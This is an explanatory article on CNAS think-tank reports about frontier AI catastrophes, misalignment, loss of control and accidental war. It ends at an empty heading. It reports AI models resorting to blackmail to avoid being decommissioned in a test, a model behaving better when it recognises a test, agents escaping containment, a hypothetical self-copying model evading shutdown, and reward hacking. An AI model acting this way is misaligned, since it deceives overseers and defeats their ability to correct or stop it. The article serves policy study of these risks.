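# CNAS scenarios of frontier AI crises, catastrophes and international instability

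## What CNAS is and how it writes about AI crises

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that studies US national security and defense policy. Since 2021, its researchers have published a series of reports on how artificial intelligence could cause accidents, mass-casualty attacks, an unintended war, or a dangerous contest between the United States and China. They write for people in government, and some have worked in government. Janet Egan worked in the Australian prime minister's department, Caleb Withers worked for several New Zealand agencies, and Daniel Remler spent three years at the State Department before joining CNAS, according to CNAS (2025). In March 2026, Hayum (2026) and other CNAS staff also responded to a request for information on the security of AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as answer questions) from the Center for AI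 Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

Much of CNAS's writing on AI crises comes from one project. It was called AI Safety and Stability in July 2023, when CNAS collected the project's early work in a digest, CNAS's *Sharper* (2023). The current project page, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, replaces "safety" with "security". The project has five lines of work: the risks of advanced AI capabilities, control over computing hardware, failures of military AI, Chinese decision-making, and the use of economic tools such as export controls. The first covers cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability and the financial sector, along with future misalignment or loss of control and the effects of US-China competition itself. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds the project. In November 2026 CNAS added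 an AI Policy Lab, which it called a major expansion of its work on AI.

CNAS states that it takes no institutional positions and that each publication reflects only its authors' views. Its authors do disagree about AI. A CNAS commentary in The Center Square (2025) blamed AI companies' publicity for the sense that human-level AI is imminent, and called for more attention to how people deploy existing systems. Another, in The Dispatch (2025), started from the view that nobody knows whether such AI is possible. Eight months later Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at CNAS, published a long report that assumes it will arrive. The views on AI catastrophe in CNAS publications are therefore those of individual authors such as Stokes, Withers and Egan.

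### The basic ideas

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the 2023 digest, CNAS staff described them as general-purpose models "at the frontier of capabilities and risks". Policy people single out these systems because they are so new that nobody has had time to learn their dangers. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes uses that definition in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) and acknowledges that AGI may not arrive in a single event or in a way outsiders can observe.

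A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as AI help with building a biological weapon. A *scenario* is a chain of events that could happen. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not to predict what will happen. Someone can accept that AI help with bioweapons is a hazard and still find a particular scenario about a terrorist group and a chatbot far-fetched, because it requires a group with the intent, a laboratory and enough luck to succeed.

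*Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper by Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the national security agencies, defines *misalignment* as a system learning to optimize for something other than the intended objective. It sets aside the broader sense of "alignment" used by some writers, which covers whether an AI system is good for society. The paper describes two ways misalignment can arise.

One is reward hacking, in which the system finds a way to score well without doing the job. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, human evaluators watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The other is goal misgeneralization. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent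 still ran to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but during training the agent could earn it either by seeking the coin or by always going right.

Misalignment differs from the ordinary unreliability that armies know well. Withers, Kim and Chiu recall the Patriot missile battery whose timing error in 1991 let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace a fault of that kind through explicit rules in the code, but a neural network's behavior emerges from as many as trillions of learned numbers rather than from such rules. Better engineering helps a weak targeting system, but if a system has learned to pick the wrong targets, more capability makes it better at finding them. A misaligned system may also pass every test if the wrong objective and the right one produce the same behavior under test conditions.

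The evidence in *Off Target* comes mostly from the AI companies' own experiments. In June 2025, Anthropic researchers gave leading models control of email accounts in a simulated company, where a model could learn that an executive planned to decommission it and was having an affair. The models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the setup unrealistic. *Off Target* accepts much of this criticism, including that observed misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems. It argues only that a failure in a contrived setting still limits what a developer can promise about other settings.

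Their stronger evidence is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. On some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. So a good test result may partly measure whether the model has recognized the test, whether or not one finds the blackmail story realistic.

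*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, another US think tank, grades it by severity. At Level 5, the control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrections no longer work and few options for containment remain. Its analysts expect loss of control to emerge gradually. Loss of control is separate from misalignment. Operators may still be able to switch off a misaligned model, and they can lose control of an aligned one if someone hacks it.

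### Stories, exercises and analytical reports

People who study AI crises have worked in three rather different forms, and the word "scenario" gets attached to all of them.

A *narrative scenario* is a story with dates and characters. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain dominates the American AI race. By early 2026 the real race had several contenders close together, so the group wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, trail OpenBrain by only a month. Such stories must specify who leads and by how much, so later events can prove them wrong. However, each added detail makes the full sequence of events less likely, even though it becomes easier to picture.

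In a *tabletop exercise*, officials and experts act out their response to a simulated crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that the research institute RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. They were held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing Cabinet members. Over two turns, the players had to deal with criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. RAND has run similar exercises on a "robot insurgency" in the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players in those exercises wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed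 response plan in place before any such crisis. These exercises provide evidence about how officials decide under pressure, but not about whether the crisis will happen, because the organizers invented the scenario.

In an *analytical report*, which has no plot or players, the author takes a hazard, works out the steps by which it could become a crisis, gathers evidence for each step and makes recommendations to the government. Most of CNAS's work on AI crises is of this kind. Stokes explains that he assumes AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether or when it will emerge, and then applies what he calls "informed speculation" grounded in the history of US-China relations.

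*Off Target* is a good example because it contains all the steps of a crisis, though it doesn't present them as a story. An agency starts by limiting its AI's data, giving it no authority to execute decisions, and confining its cyber work to a sealed environment. As the model improves, each limit makes it less useful than it could be: an analyst's assistant would do more with wider access to data, a planning tool needs a link to the command system, and a cyber tool works best on the open internet. So the agency loosens the limits. War then produces conditions that no test covered, and a flaw left by training shows up in the model's behavior. If the model is good enough at hacking, it may copy itself to outside computers, and its operators then lose most of their means of changing it or shutting it down. If it helps to build other AI systems, it may skew their training data and pass its flaw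 to its successors.

Withers, Kim and Chiu attach no date or probability to any of this, and some steps in the scenario are more plausible than others. Pressure to loosen limits requires only that agencies want more from their tools, and militaries already use AI in war. According to *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), a Foreign Policy article that CNAS reposted, US forces used AI to help prioritize targets and build strike packages in the war on Iran. Self-copying was the least plausible step. Withers, Kim and Chiu wrote that as recently as 2025 it had not been a pressing concern, because models lacked the skill to do it against reasonably secure systems. It has since become more plausible. Ben Hayum opens *Sovereign Agents*, a late 2026 CNAS report on the path to irreversible loss of control, by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed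 that summer that some of their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Escaping a test environment falls short of setting up an independent copy that the developer cannot reach, but it is a step toward it.

CNAS has a Gaming Lab that could run an AI exercise, but none of the games described on the lab's page is about an AI crisis. The lab designs unclassified wargames, strategy games and tabletop exercises. It prepared *Bad Blood*, about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, for a committee of the House of Representatives. Other games cover nuclear escalation over Taiwan, Iranian weapons of mass destruction, a conflict in the East China Sea and economic measures in a Taiwan war. The closest to AI is *When the Chips Are Down*, about Chinese pressure on Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The page gives examples rather than a full catalog, so there may be an AI exercise that it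 doesn't mention. In the acknowledgments of CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Withers thanks the participants in a 2024 CNAS event, but nothing there suggests that they played out a crisis. Stokes recommends that US policymakers hold a scenario exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, but he does not report the results of one.

CNAS's descriptions of the project's publications also don't suggest that any of them is a scenario told date by date, like *AI 2027*. The authors' beliefs about how officials would behave in an AI crisis therefore rest on argument and historical analogy, and the closest thing to a direct test of those beliefs comes from RAND.

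### The main works, 2021 to 2026

All of these are reports or working papers except two commentaries, marked as such.

- January 2021: Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, *AI and International Stability*, on inadvertent war between states that use military AI.
- May 2023: Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, "China Is Flirting with AI Catastrophe" (commentary in Foreign Affairs), on China as the place where a disaster might start.
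- July 2023: Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*, on five pathways by which military AI could undermine stability between the two countries.
- June 2024: Drexel and Caleb Withers, *Catalyzing Crisis*, on AI catastrophes in general, with a ranking of crises by size.
- August 2024: Drexel and Withers, *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, on AI help with biological weapons.
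- April 2025: Drexel, *Promethean Rivalry*, on US-China rivalry over a technology whose effect on world politics he compares to that of nuclear weapons.
- September 2025: Withers, *Tipping the Scales*, on AI that favors attackers over defenders in cyberspace.
- November 2025: Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, on a government unready for AI emergencies.
- March 2026: Withers, Kim and Chiu, *Off Target*, on misaligned AI in national security agencies.
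- July 2026: CNAS (2026), a commentary on the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment that month.
- August 2026: Stokes, *Superpowers and AGI*, on conflict or disaster as the two powers approach AGI.
- September 2026: Scharre, *The AGI Moment*, on the approach of general-purpose AI to human-level performance.
- Late 2026: Hayum, *Sovereign Agents*, on irreversible loss of control.

Two further reports from 2026 focus more on Chinese AI as a security problem than on any single crisis. CNAS summarizes both in *Sharper* (2026), a digest of its work on China. In *Red Lines*, Remler assesses the dangers of China's most advanced models. In *Adversarial Distillation*, Remler and Hayum describe how Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models. CNAS names the financial sector among the project's hazards, but the project's list includes no report devoted to it.

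## The 2024 framework for AI catastrophes

Most of the reports listed above cover one hazard each, but CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) covers AI catastrophes in general. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote it for national security officials about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, when public worries about AI ranged from biased software to human extinction. They complained that people often used "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. They set out to distinguish the two, explain why officials should worry about catastrophes in particular, and describe what makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

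### Ranking crises by a state's ability to respond

Drexel and Withers rank crises by how well a state can respond to them. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response and causes large-scale loss of life or economic damage, and the government at first manages it badly or cannot manage it at all. An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

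Drexel and Withers urge officials to focus on catastrophes for several reasons. The AI capabilities that could cause one are closer to development than those that could end civilization, and the risk is less speculative. Many AI catastrophes would also be new versions of dangers that Washington already treats as priorities, such as a biological attack or a financial meltdown. Drexel and Withers also thought that catastrophes were being overlooked amid more prominent debates about extinction and the bias and discrimination that AI already causes. In its announcement of the report, CNAS (2024) stated without qualification that catastrophic risks are more likely than existential ones, but gave no figures. Drexel and Withers were more careful about timing, and judged that current deep-learning systems did not yet obviously change the risk in any one field.

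The ranking measures an event against the government that has to deal with it, so the same physical event can fall into different classes. If the same virus escaped from laboratories in two countries of equal size, one country might detect it within days and isolate the early cases, with a regional health office running the response. The other might hide the outbreak for a month and lose a hundred thousand people. Only the second country would have had a catastrophe under this ranking.

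This is consistent with disaster research. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) aims to identify hazards that escalate to catastrophe when they meet corresponding vulnerabilities and exposures, so the outcome depends on more than the hazard itself. The CNAS definition also requires large losses, so a small accident does not count as a catastrophe even if officials handle it badly.

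The framework's definition of a catastrophe includes mismanagement of the crisis. This is useful for planners, because a government that cannot prevent an AI accident may still keep it from becoming a catastrophe. RAND analysts make a similar case when they write that resilience matters more as AI risk becomes more severe and more systemic. The definition also makes forecasting harder, because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe without judging the government that will be in office at the time. It affects the CNAS claim that AI catastrophes are likelier to start in China too, since that claim rests partly on the Communist Party's record of mismanaging crises, which is already part of the definition.

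Other sources define these terms differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines a catastrophe as a threat to massive populations from which they can eventually recover, and an existential event as one that permanently rules out recovery. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, those from which humanity could not recover. US government work on the subject sets a higher threshold. RAND (2024), in an assessment that followed from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, reserves "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at a global scale. A banking collapse confined to the United States could be a catastrophe under Drexel and Withers's definition and still fall below that threshold. The choice of terms has some practical importance because, as *Dimensional Characterization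 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out, discussions of catastrophic and existential risk sometimes lead to different recommendations.

### New capabilities and technical failures

Drexel and Withers doubted that anyone could predict the most likely AI catastrophes, because so much depends on where people deploy the technology. They sorted earlier research into four "dimensions" of AI safety, covering twenty-two issues, instead of listing disasters. Most of the terms come from computer science and from research on human-machine interaction and industrial accidents.

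The new capabilities dimension covers three issues. *Dangerous capabilities* are skills that could do serious harm, such as designing a toxin. *Emergent capabilities* appear as developers build larger models, though nobody designed or predicted them. *Latent capabilities* are already present in a model but go unnoticed until somebody finds the right prompt or connects the right tool. A model can therefore pass its tests before release and turn out months later to have a skill that no tester looked for.

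The framework next lists technical failures. *Alignment* is the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, and the framework groups it with specification gaming, explained below. *Loss of control* is defined earlier. *Robustness* is the ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. *Calibration* is the match between a system's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90 percent confidence, nine in ten are right. In an *adversarial attack*, someone crafts an input to make the system fail. *Explainability and interpretability* concern whether people can find out why a system produced a given output.

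*AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, divides accidents more coarsely, into failures of robustness, specification and assurance (when operators cannot adequately monitor or control the system). It lists fast-paced operation among the factors that make accidents more likely. In March 2026, the New Lines Institute still held that general-purpose models could not meet the bar for safety-critical uses, because they are unreliable and because people struggle to interpret them or intervene in their inner workings while they run.

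*Specification gaming* is another name for reward hacking, as in the earlier case of the robotic arm that only appeared to grasp an object. It happens because developers can rarely specify everything they want. They instead choose something measurable that usually correlates with it, and training then searches for any behavior that raises the measure, including behavior they didn't anticipate. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average without ever finishing the race.

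This fault can get worse as a system improves, because a stronger system searches more widely and finds loopholes that a weak one rarely would. Developers can penalize each trick they discover, but the ones they haven't noticed remain. Replacing the score with a human judge doesn't remove the problem either, because the system can learn to please the judge. If analysts rate an intelligence tool on how useful they find its summaries, it may earn high marks by confirming what they already believe. That failure causes no visible accident, so the agency could go on using the tool for years.

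### People and machines in complex systems

A model that works well on its own can still cause an accident once an organization builds it into a power grid or a command post. Drexel and Withers list eight issues with this kind of integration, five of which concern the people who work with the model.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Operator trust* is the broader problem of matching reliance on a system to how reliable it is, since an operator who distrusts a good system also makes mistakes. The *lumberjack effect*, named after an analogy in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021), is that the more of a task a machine takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the worse the result when it fails. *Eroded sensitivity to operations* means that staff become less aware of what a system is doing from moment to moment. *Deskilling*,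 or *enfeeblement* when it affects a whole society, is the loss of abilities that people no longer practice. A Just Security article about national security staff cites a study suggesting that continuous exposure to AI might deskill endoscopists, the doctors who examine the gut with a camera.

Governments often answer worries about AI by promising to keep a human in the loop, but automation bias can weaken that safeguard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people favoring a system's output even when they have contradictory information. Some people approve a wrong recommendation, and others miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Even diligent people can make these errors, because checking a hundred correct alerts teaches them that checking is a waste of time.

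Suppose, for illustration, that a system gives a wrong warning in 10 of every 1,000 cases, and an attentive officer catches nine of those errors, so one gets through. If the officer comes to trust the machine and catches only one, nine get through, which is hardly better than the machine alone. The formal procedure is the same in both cases, since a human approves every decision.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that a required human check can add to the mental load on people under stress and so make accidents more likely. This suggests that the design of the job matters more than the rule requiring a human check, though it isn't an argument for removing people. Wickens, for example, reports an experiment with a fallible air-traffic-control aid that bears on the benefits of making automation more transparent to its operator.

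The other three issues concern the system as a whole. *Emergent behavior* arises from the interaction of several parts and does not appear in any of them alone. *Release and proliferation* is the spread of a model beyond its developer's control. This is hardest to reverse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Tight coupling* means that each step in a process immediately triggers the next, leaving no time for someone to notice a fault and stop it.

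The idea of tight coupling comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow contrasted organizations such as universities, where one canceled lecture changes little else, with those such as nuclear plants, where a stuck valve can affect everything downstream within minutes. He thought accidents would happen sooner or later, however careful the staff, in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions, meaning that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) used 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm to argue that automated markets have both properties.

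AI tightens coupling mainly by removing people, who slow processes down. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped wipe nearly $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, and the market took over half an hour to correct itself (Goehmann 2025, *AI and stock market*). An exchange added a little slack by halting trading in one stock-index future for five seconds, which helped its price begin to recover.

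Perrow's theory can make accidents look more inevitable than they are. *Machine Failing* (2024) revisits the Patriot failure of 1991. Technical specialists knew about the timing error and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without a reboot. Ordinary diligence could have prevented the accident despite the tight coupling. A government should therefore slow an AI system down or build in breaks if Perrow's theory fits it. If the system is more like the Patriot, the money is better spent on maintenance and on engineers who talk to the soldiers using their software.

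### The conditions of development

The last dimension concerns the companies and countries that build AI. *Corporate and geopolitical competitive pressures* give developers a reason to release a system before they have finished testing it. A *deficient safety culture* means that staff don't report problems or managers don't act on them. *Systemic underinvestment in technical safety R&D* means that too little of the money spent on AI goes to making it safe. *Social resilience* is a society's ability to absorb a shock, and Drexel and Withers write that AI can weaken it by degrading the information the public depends on. *Engineering memory life cycles* are the periods over which a profession forgets its failures, as the engineers who remember them retire and their successors make the same mistakes.

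The framework lists competition as a cause of accidents, yet it also calls AI "strategically indispensable" and says the United States should pursue it ambitiously. It argues that safety and ambition support each other, because a serious accident could turn the public against the technology and hold it back. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes this general way of thinking, objecting that the military push for AI hands decisions about acceptable risk to technologists, when legislatures and other governing bodies made such decisions for earlier technologies. A military that believes it is in a race can accept a lower standard of safety without anyone voting for it, and none of the issues in the framework quite covers this.

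Drexel and Withers think the issues are most likely to produce a catastrophe in combination. They don't say which combinations matter most or how much weight to give each issue, so the framework works as a checklist but can't be used to estimate risk.

### Past incidents as hints

Drexel and Withers write that past incidents in finance, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and nuclear command "hint at" possible AI catastrophes. They don't name individual cases in their summary, but it is easy to find one for each field.

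The flash crash of 2010 is the obvious example for finance. For chemical weapons, the OECD's *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022) records a demonstration in which researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals repurposed a drug-discovery AI model. Within six hours, it had generated over 40,000 potentially lethal compounds, including nerve agents like VX. These were only computer designs, and someone would still have had to make and deliver the chemical to use it as a weapon. In cybersecurity, the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk. And in 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

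Only the chemical case involved AI in the modern sense. In the other three, ordinary software failed or spread faster than people could follow. Those three are reasonable evidence that automation in tightly coupled systems is dangerous, and AI gives organizations a reason to automate more. But they provide little evidence about whether new AI capabilities will create different kinds of danger.

### An illustration: a market crash through all four dimensions

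Drexel and Withers name financial meltdown among the AI catastrophes. Gary Gensler, as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, predicted in 2023 that AI would cause a financial crisis unless regulators acted soon. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) found that the warning had largely gone unheeded. Hall, at the Bank of England, worked through a thought experiment in *Monsters in the deep?* about "deep trading agents", neural networks that select and execute trading strategies themselves. The following story is invented to illustrate how these issues could combine. It isn't taken from the CNAS report and is not a forecast.

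It begins with the conditions of development. A few large funds hand their trading to AI agents and earn more than their rivals, so the rivals follow before their risk teams have finished testing. Building a model from scratch costs too much, so most of the funds use the same two or three. The traders who worked through the 2008 financial crisis have largely retired.

The agents have new capabilities. They can read the news and move money across many markets in seconds. They can also infer from small price changes what the other agents are about to do, a latent capability that no tester looked for.

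There is also a technical failure. Each fund rewards its agent for profit, subject to a limit on risk, which it measures by how much prices have moved recently. The agents learn to buy assets whose prices rarely move but occasionally collapse. Measured risk stays low while real risk climbs, which is specification gaming. A human trader who noticed the trick might hold back out of conscience or fear of prosecution. In *Artificial Insider*, a study of insider trading by AI systems, Manabat (2026) observes that such systems face neither moral counterweights nor criminal penalties. The agents are also poorly calibrated, because their training data contains no comparable crisis, and they report high confidence throughout.

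The remaining risk comes from the integration of AI into the market. After many good months, the risk managers approve whatever the agents propose. One afternoon a data supplier publishes a wrong figure. One agent sells, the price drops, and the drop pushes other agents over their risk limits, so they sell too. Goehmann warns that even small data errors can have outsized consequences now that algorithms drive the vast majority of trades.

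Two changes that each look tolerable can together make a crash much larger. Suppose every dollar of selling lowers prices enough to trigger another *r* dollars of selling. The total is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below one. If *r* is 0.5 in an ordinary market, an initial dollar of selling grows to two dollars. Now suppose the funds' reliance on the same models adds 0.2 to *r*, and that *r* rises by another 0.2 because the human buyers who used to step in have lost the skill or authority to do so. Either change alone brings the total to about $3.30. Both together raise *r* to 0.9 and the total to ten dollars, five times the ordinary amount. At *r* = 1, the selling doesn't die out by itself, and someone has to stop it.

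A crash becomes a catastrophe only if the losses reach the banks that lent to the funds, and then the businesses and households that depend on those banks. Whether they spread that far depends on the government's competence. If the central bank lends quickly and people believe officials, the damage may stay within the financial industry. If officials hesitate for several days while AI-generated rumors set off bank runs, the country could face unpaid wages and a deep recession.

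The evidence for the early part of this scenario is much better than for the end. Besides the flash crash of 2010, there was a plunge in Japanese and US shares on August 5, 2024, which the International Monetary Fund linked to algorithmic trading, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* by Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok. Neither event brought down the financial system. The paper also notes that the 2024 plunge is missing from existing databases of AI incidents, even though the best-known one holds over 1,000 cases. This is another example of the problem of engineering memory, because an industry will find it hard to learn from near misses it doesn't record.

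### The recommendations

Drexel and Withers make five recommendations:

- AI companies, officials and journalists should clearly separate "catastrophic" from "existential" risks.
- The departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, with other agencies, should examine more broadly the risks of putting AI into high-impact fields such as finance, biosecurity and nuclear command.
- Policymakers should support better testing of what foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) can do.
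- The US government should plan for AI catastrophes that start abroad, and strengthen the country's resilience to them.
- The United States and its allies should set up international measures to limit catastrophes, for example by extending the norms they have promoted on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command.

The report reached at least some of its intended readers. In July 2024, Drexel discussed the subject on the CNAS panel *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* (2024) with a House homeland security staff director and officials from the State Department and the Homeland Security office that counters weapons of mass destruction. The agency reviews were meant to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

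### Does the focus on catastrophes postpone the larger danger?

Someone who worries about extinction can accept everything Drexel and Withers say about likelihood and still reject their priorities. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI catastrophe that would kill a million people has a 10 percent chance of happening and extinction has a 0.1 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is then 100,000 from the catastrophe and about eight million from extinction, so knowing which risk is more likely does not settle which deserves more attention.

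The CNAS framework answers this by describing existential risk as more speculative. If nobody can tell whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million, multiplying it by the size of the harm gives no useful guidance, and officials do better to work on dangers they can analyze. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* reaches a similar conclusion for now, arguing that resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent. The CNAS framework does not resolve the disagreement over how much weight a very uncertain probability should carry.

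Another line of criticism denies that catastrophic and existential risks are separate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a single decisive event with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that AI well short of human level could raise existential risk from other sources. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes extinction separately, includes a path from catastrophe to an existential outcome. If these papers are right, a program to prevent catastrophes also somewhat reduces the risk of extinction, which helps Drexel and Withers in practice but weakens their demand for a clean division. In the 2022 act, Congress called for a single assessment covering both risks.

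The argument that existential risks are distant has also weakened. Drexel and Withers wrote in 2024 that the capabilities relevant to existential risk were further off. As late as December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* still maintained that none of the preconditions for such a catastrophe, including strategic misalignment, had materialized. The escapes from test environments that Hayum cites, from the summer of 2026, fall far short of an existential event, but they make it harder to put off the subject.

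### Does it crowd out present harms?

Other critics think that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from people whom AI is hurting now. CNAS itself published this complaint nine months before *Catalyzing Crisis*, in a commentary in The Messenger (2023). It argued that proposals to regulate frontier AI did too little about some of the most acute dangers, which came from AI tools that already threatened individual health and well-being. Drexel and Withers acknowledge these harms and do not rank them below catastrophes. They address national security officials, who are responsible for threats such as bioterrorism and nuclear escalation and would not normally be the ones to fix a biased hiring program.

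The available evidence mostly concerns existential risk, and it gives the critics limited support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read existential-risk narratives became more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms largely unsupported, and cites evidence that attention to those harms has held steady or grown. But an experiment on individuals cannot show how a ministry divides its staff and money. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the 2026 survey also covers, argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recommends treating short- and long-term risks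 together because regulators will have to deal with both.

The experiment also weakens Drexel and Withers's own claim that debates about bias and extinction distract people from catastrophes, since Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction raised concern about catastrophes. Drexel and Withers also mention that OpenAI and Anthropic had set up programs for catastrophic risk, and that 28 countries had signed a declaration recognizing AI's potential for catastrophic harm, so the subject was already getting attention in 2023. Their claim seems more plausible for Congress. The House task force on AI published a 273-page report at the end of 2024, and the Center for AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025) counted one use of the word "catastrophic" in it, in a footnote.

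## Accidental war and nuclear escalation

Drexel and Withers listed nuclear command among the fields where an AI catastrophe might occur. Two other CNAS reports examine how AI could help cause a war or nuclear exchange that no government chose. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, covers military AI in general. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, covers nuclear weapons in the rivalry between the United States, Russia and China. Both deal with *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows more severe through accident, misreading or machine action rather than by deliberate decision.

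### How a war nobody chose could begin

Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown. In 2021, military spending on AI was still modest, and armed forces seemed to be adopting it much as they had adopted computers. But Horowitz and Scharre still saw several ways AI could start or widen a conflict.

The competitive pressure in Drexel and Withers's framework also applies between armed forces. Two rivals may both deploy systems they haven't fully tested because each fears that the other will move first. The pressure is greatest just before and during wars. In the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, and Drexel and Withers write that none of these matured until after the war. Armed forces want weapons that work, which should restrain them somewhat. But they also treat accidents as a normal part of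 military life, even in training, and may accept more risk than a civilian operator would.

A system that has passed its tests can still fail in conditions it never met in training. Machine learning usually needs many examples, and there are few of the opening hours of a war. Human soldiers can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous vessel follows its programming even when a commander on the spot would see that the rules no longer made sense, so leaders who send one into a crisis commit themselves in advance to whatever it does there. The most dated part of the argument is Horowitz and Scharre's claim that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance, for which they cited a critique of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Models now handle vague instructions much better, although the tests described later in this section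 suggest that they often do so inconsistently.

Faster combat makes mistakes harder to contain. Chinese military writers have described a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans a "hyperwar", in which combat moves faster than people can follow. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so both sides may hand machines decisions they would rather keep. Friendly fire, civilian deaths and poor judgment occur in every war. If machines control the response, one such error can set off a chain of retaliation before anyone can step in.

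If an autonomous aircraft mistakenly fires on a patrol, the patrol's government cannot tell whether political leaders ordered the attack or the software failed. Even a stray border crossing may raise tension, and drones have already been involved in incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. Autonomous weapons may also make wars harder to end, because an underwater drone that is out of contact can't receive an order to stop. British and American troops had a similar problem in 1815, when they fought the Battle of New Orleans because news of the peace treaty their negotiators had signed hadn't reached them.

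In an invented example, two navies patrol a disputed strait with robot boats. One navy has rushed its boats into service after trials in calm, empty water. One night, when the strait is crowded, the software on one of these boats misclassifies a fishing crew's flares as a missile launch, and the boat fires on the other navy's boats. They fire back within seconds. A dozen boats sink before either navy's duty officer reaches a telephone, and each government has recordings of the other side shooting.

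Nobody has made a decision up to this point, but the next step is up to the two governments. Horowitz and Scharre accept that people would in most cases still decide how to respond to an incident. A war is much less plausible than the small clash, because it would require leaders either to mistake the clash for a deliberate attack or to have delegated the larger response to machines as well.

AI could also make such wars less likely by giving governments better intelligence about their rivals' strength, which may discourage them from starting wars they would lose. Horowitz and Scharre mention this possibility but don't estimate which effect will be stronger.

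### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

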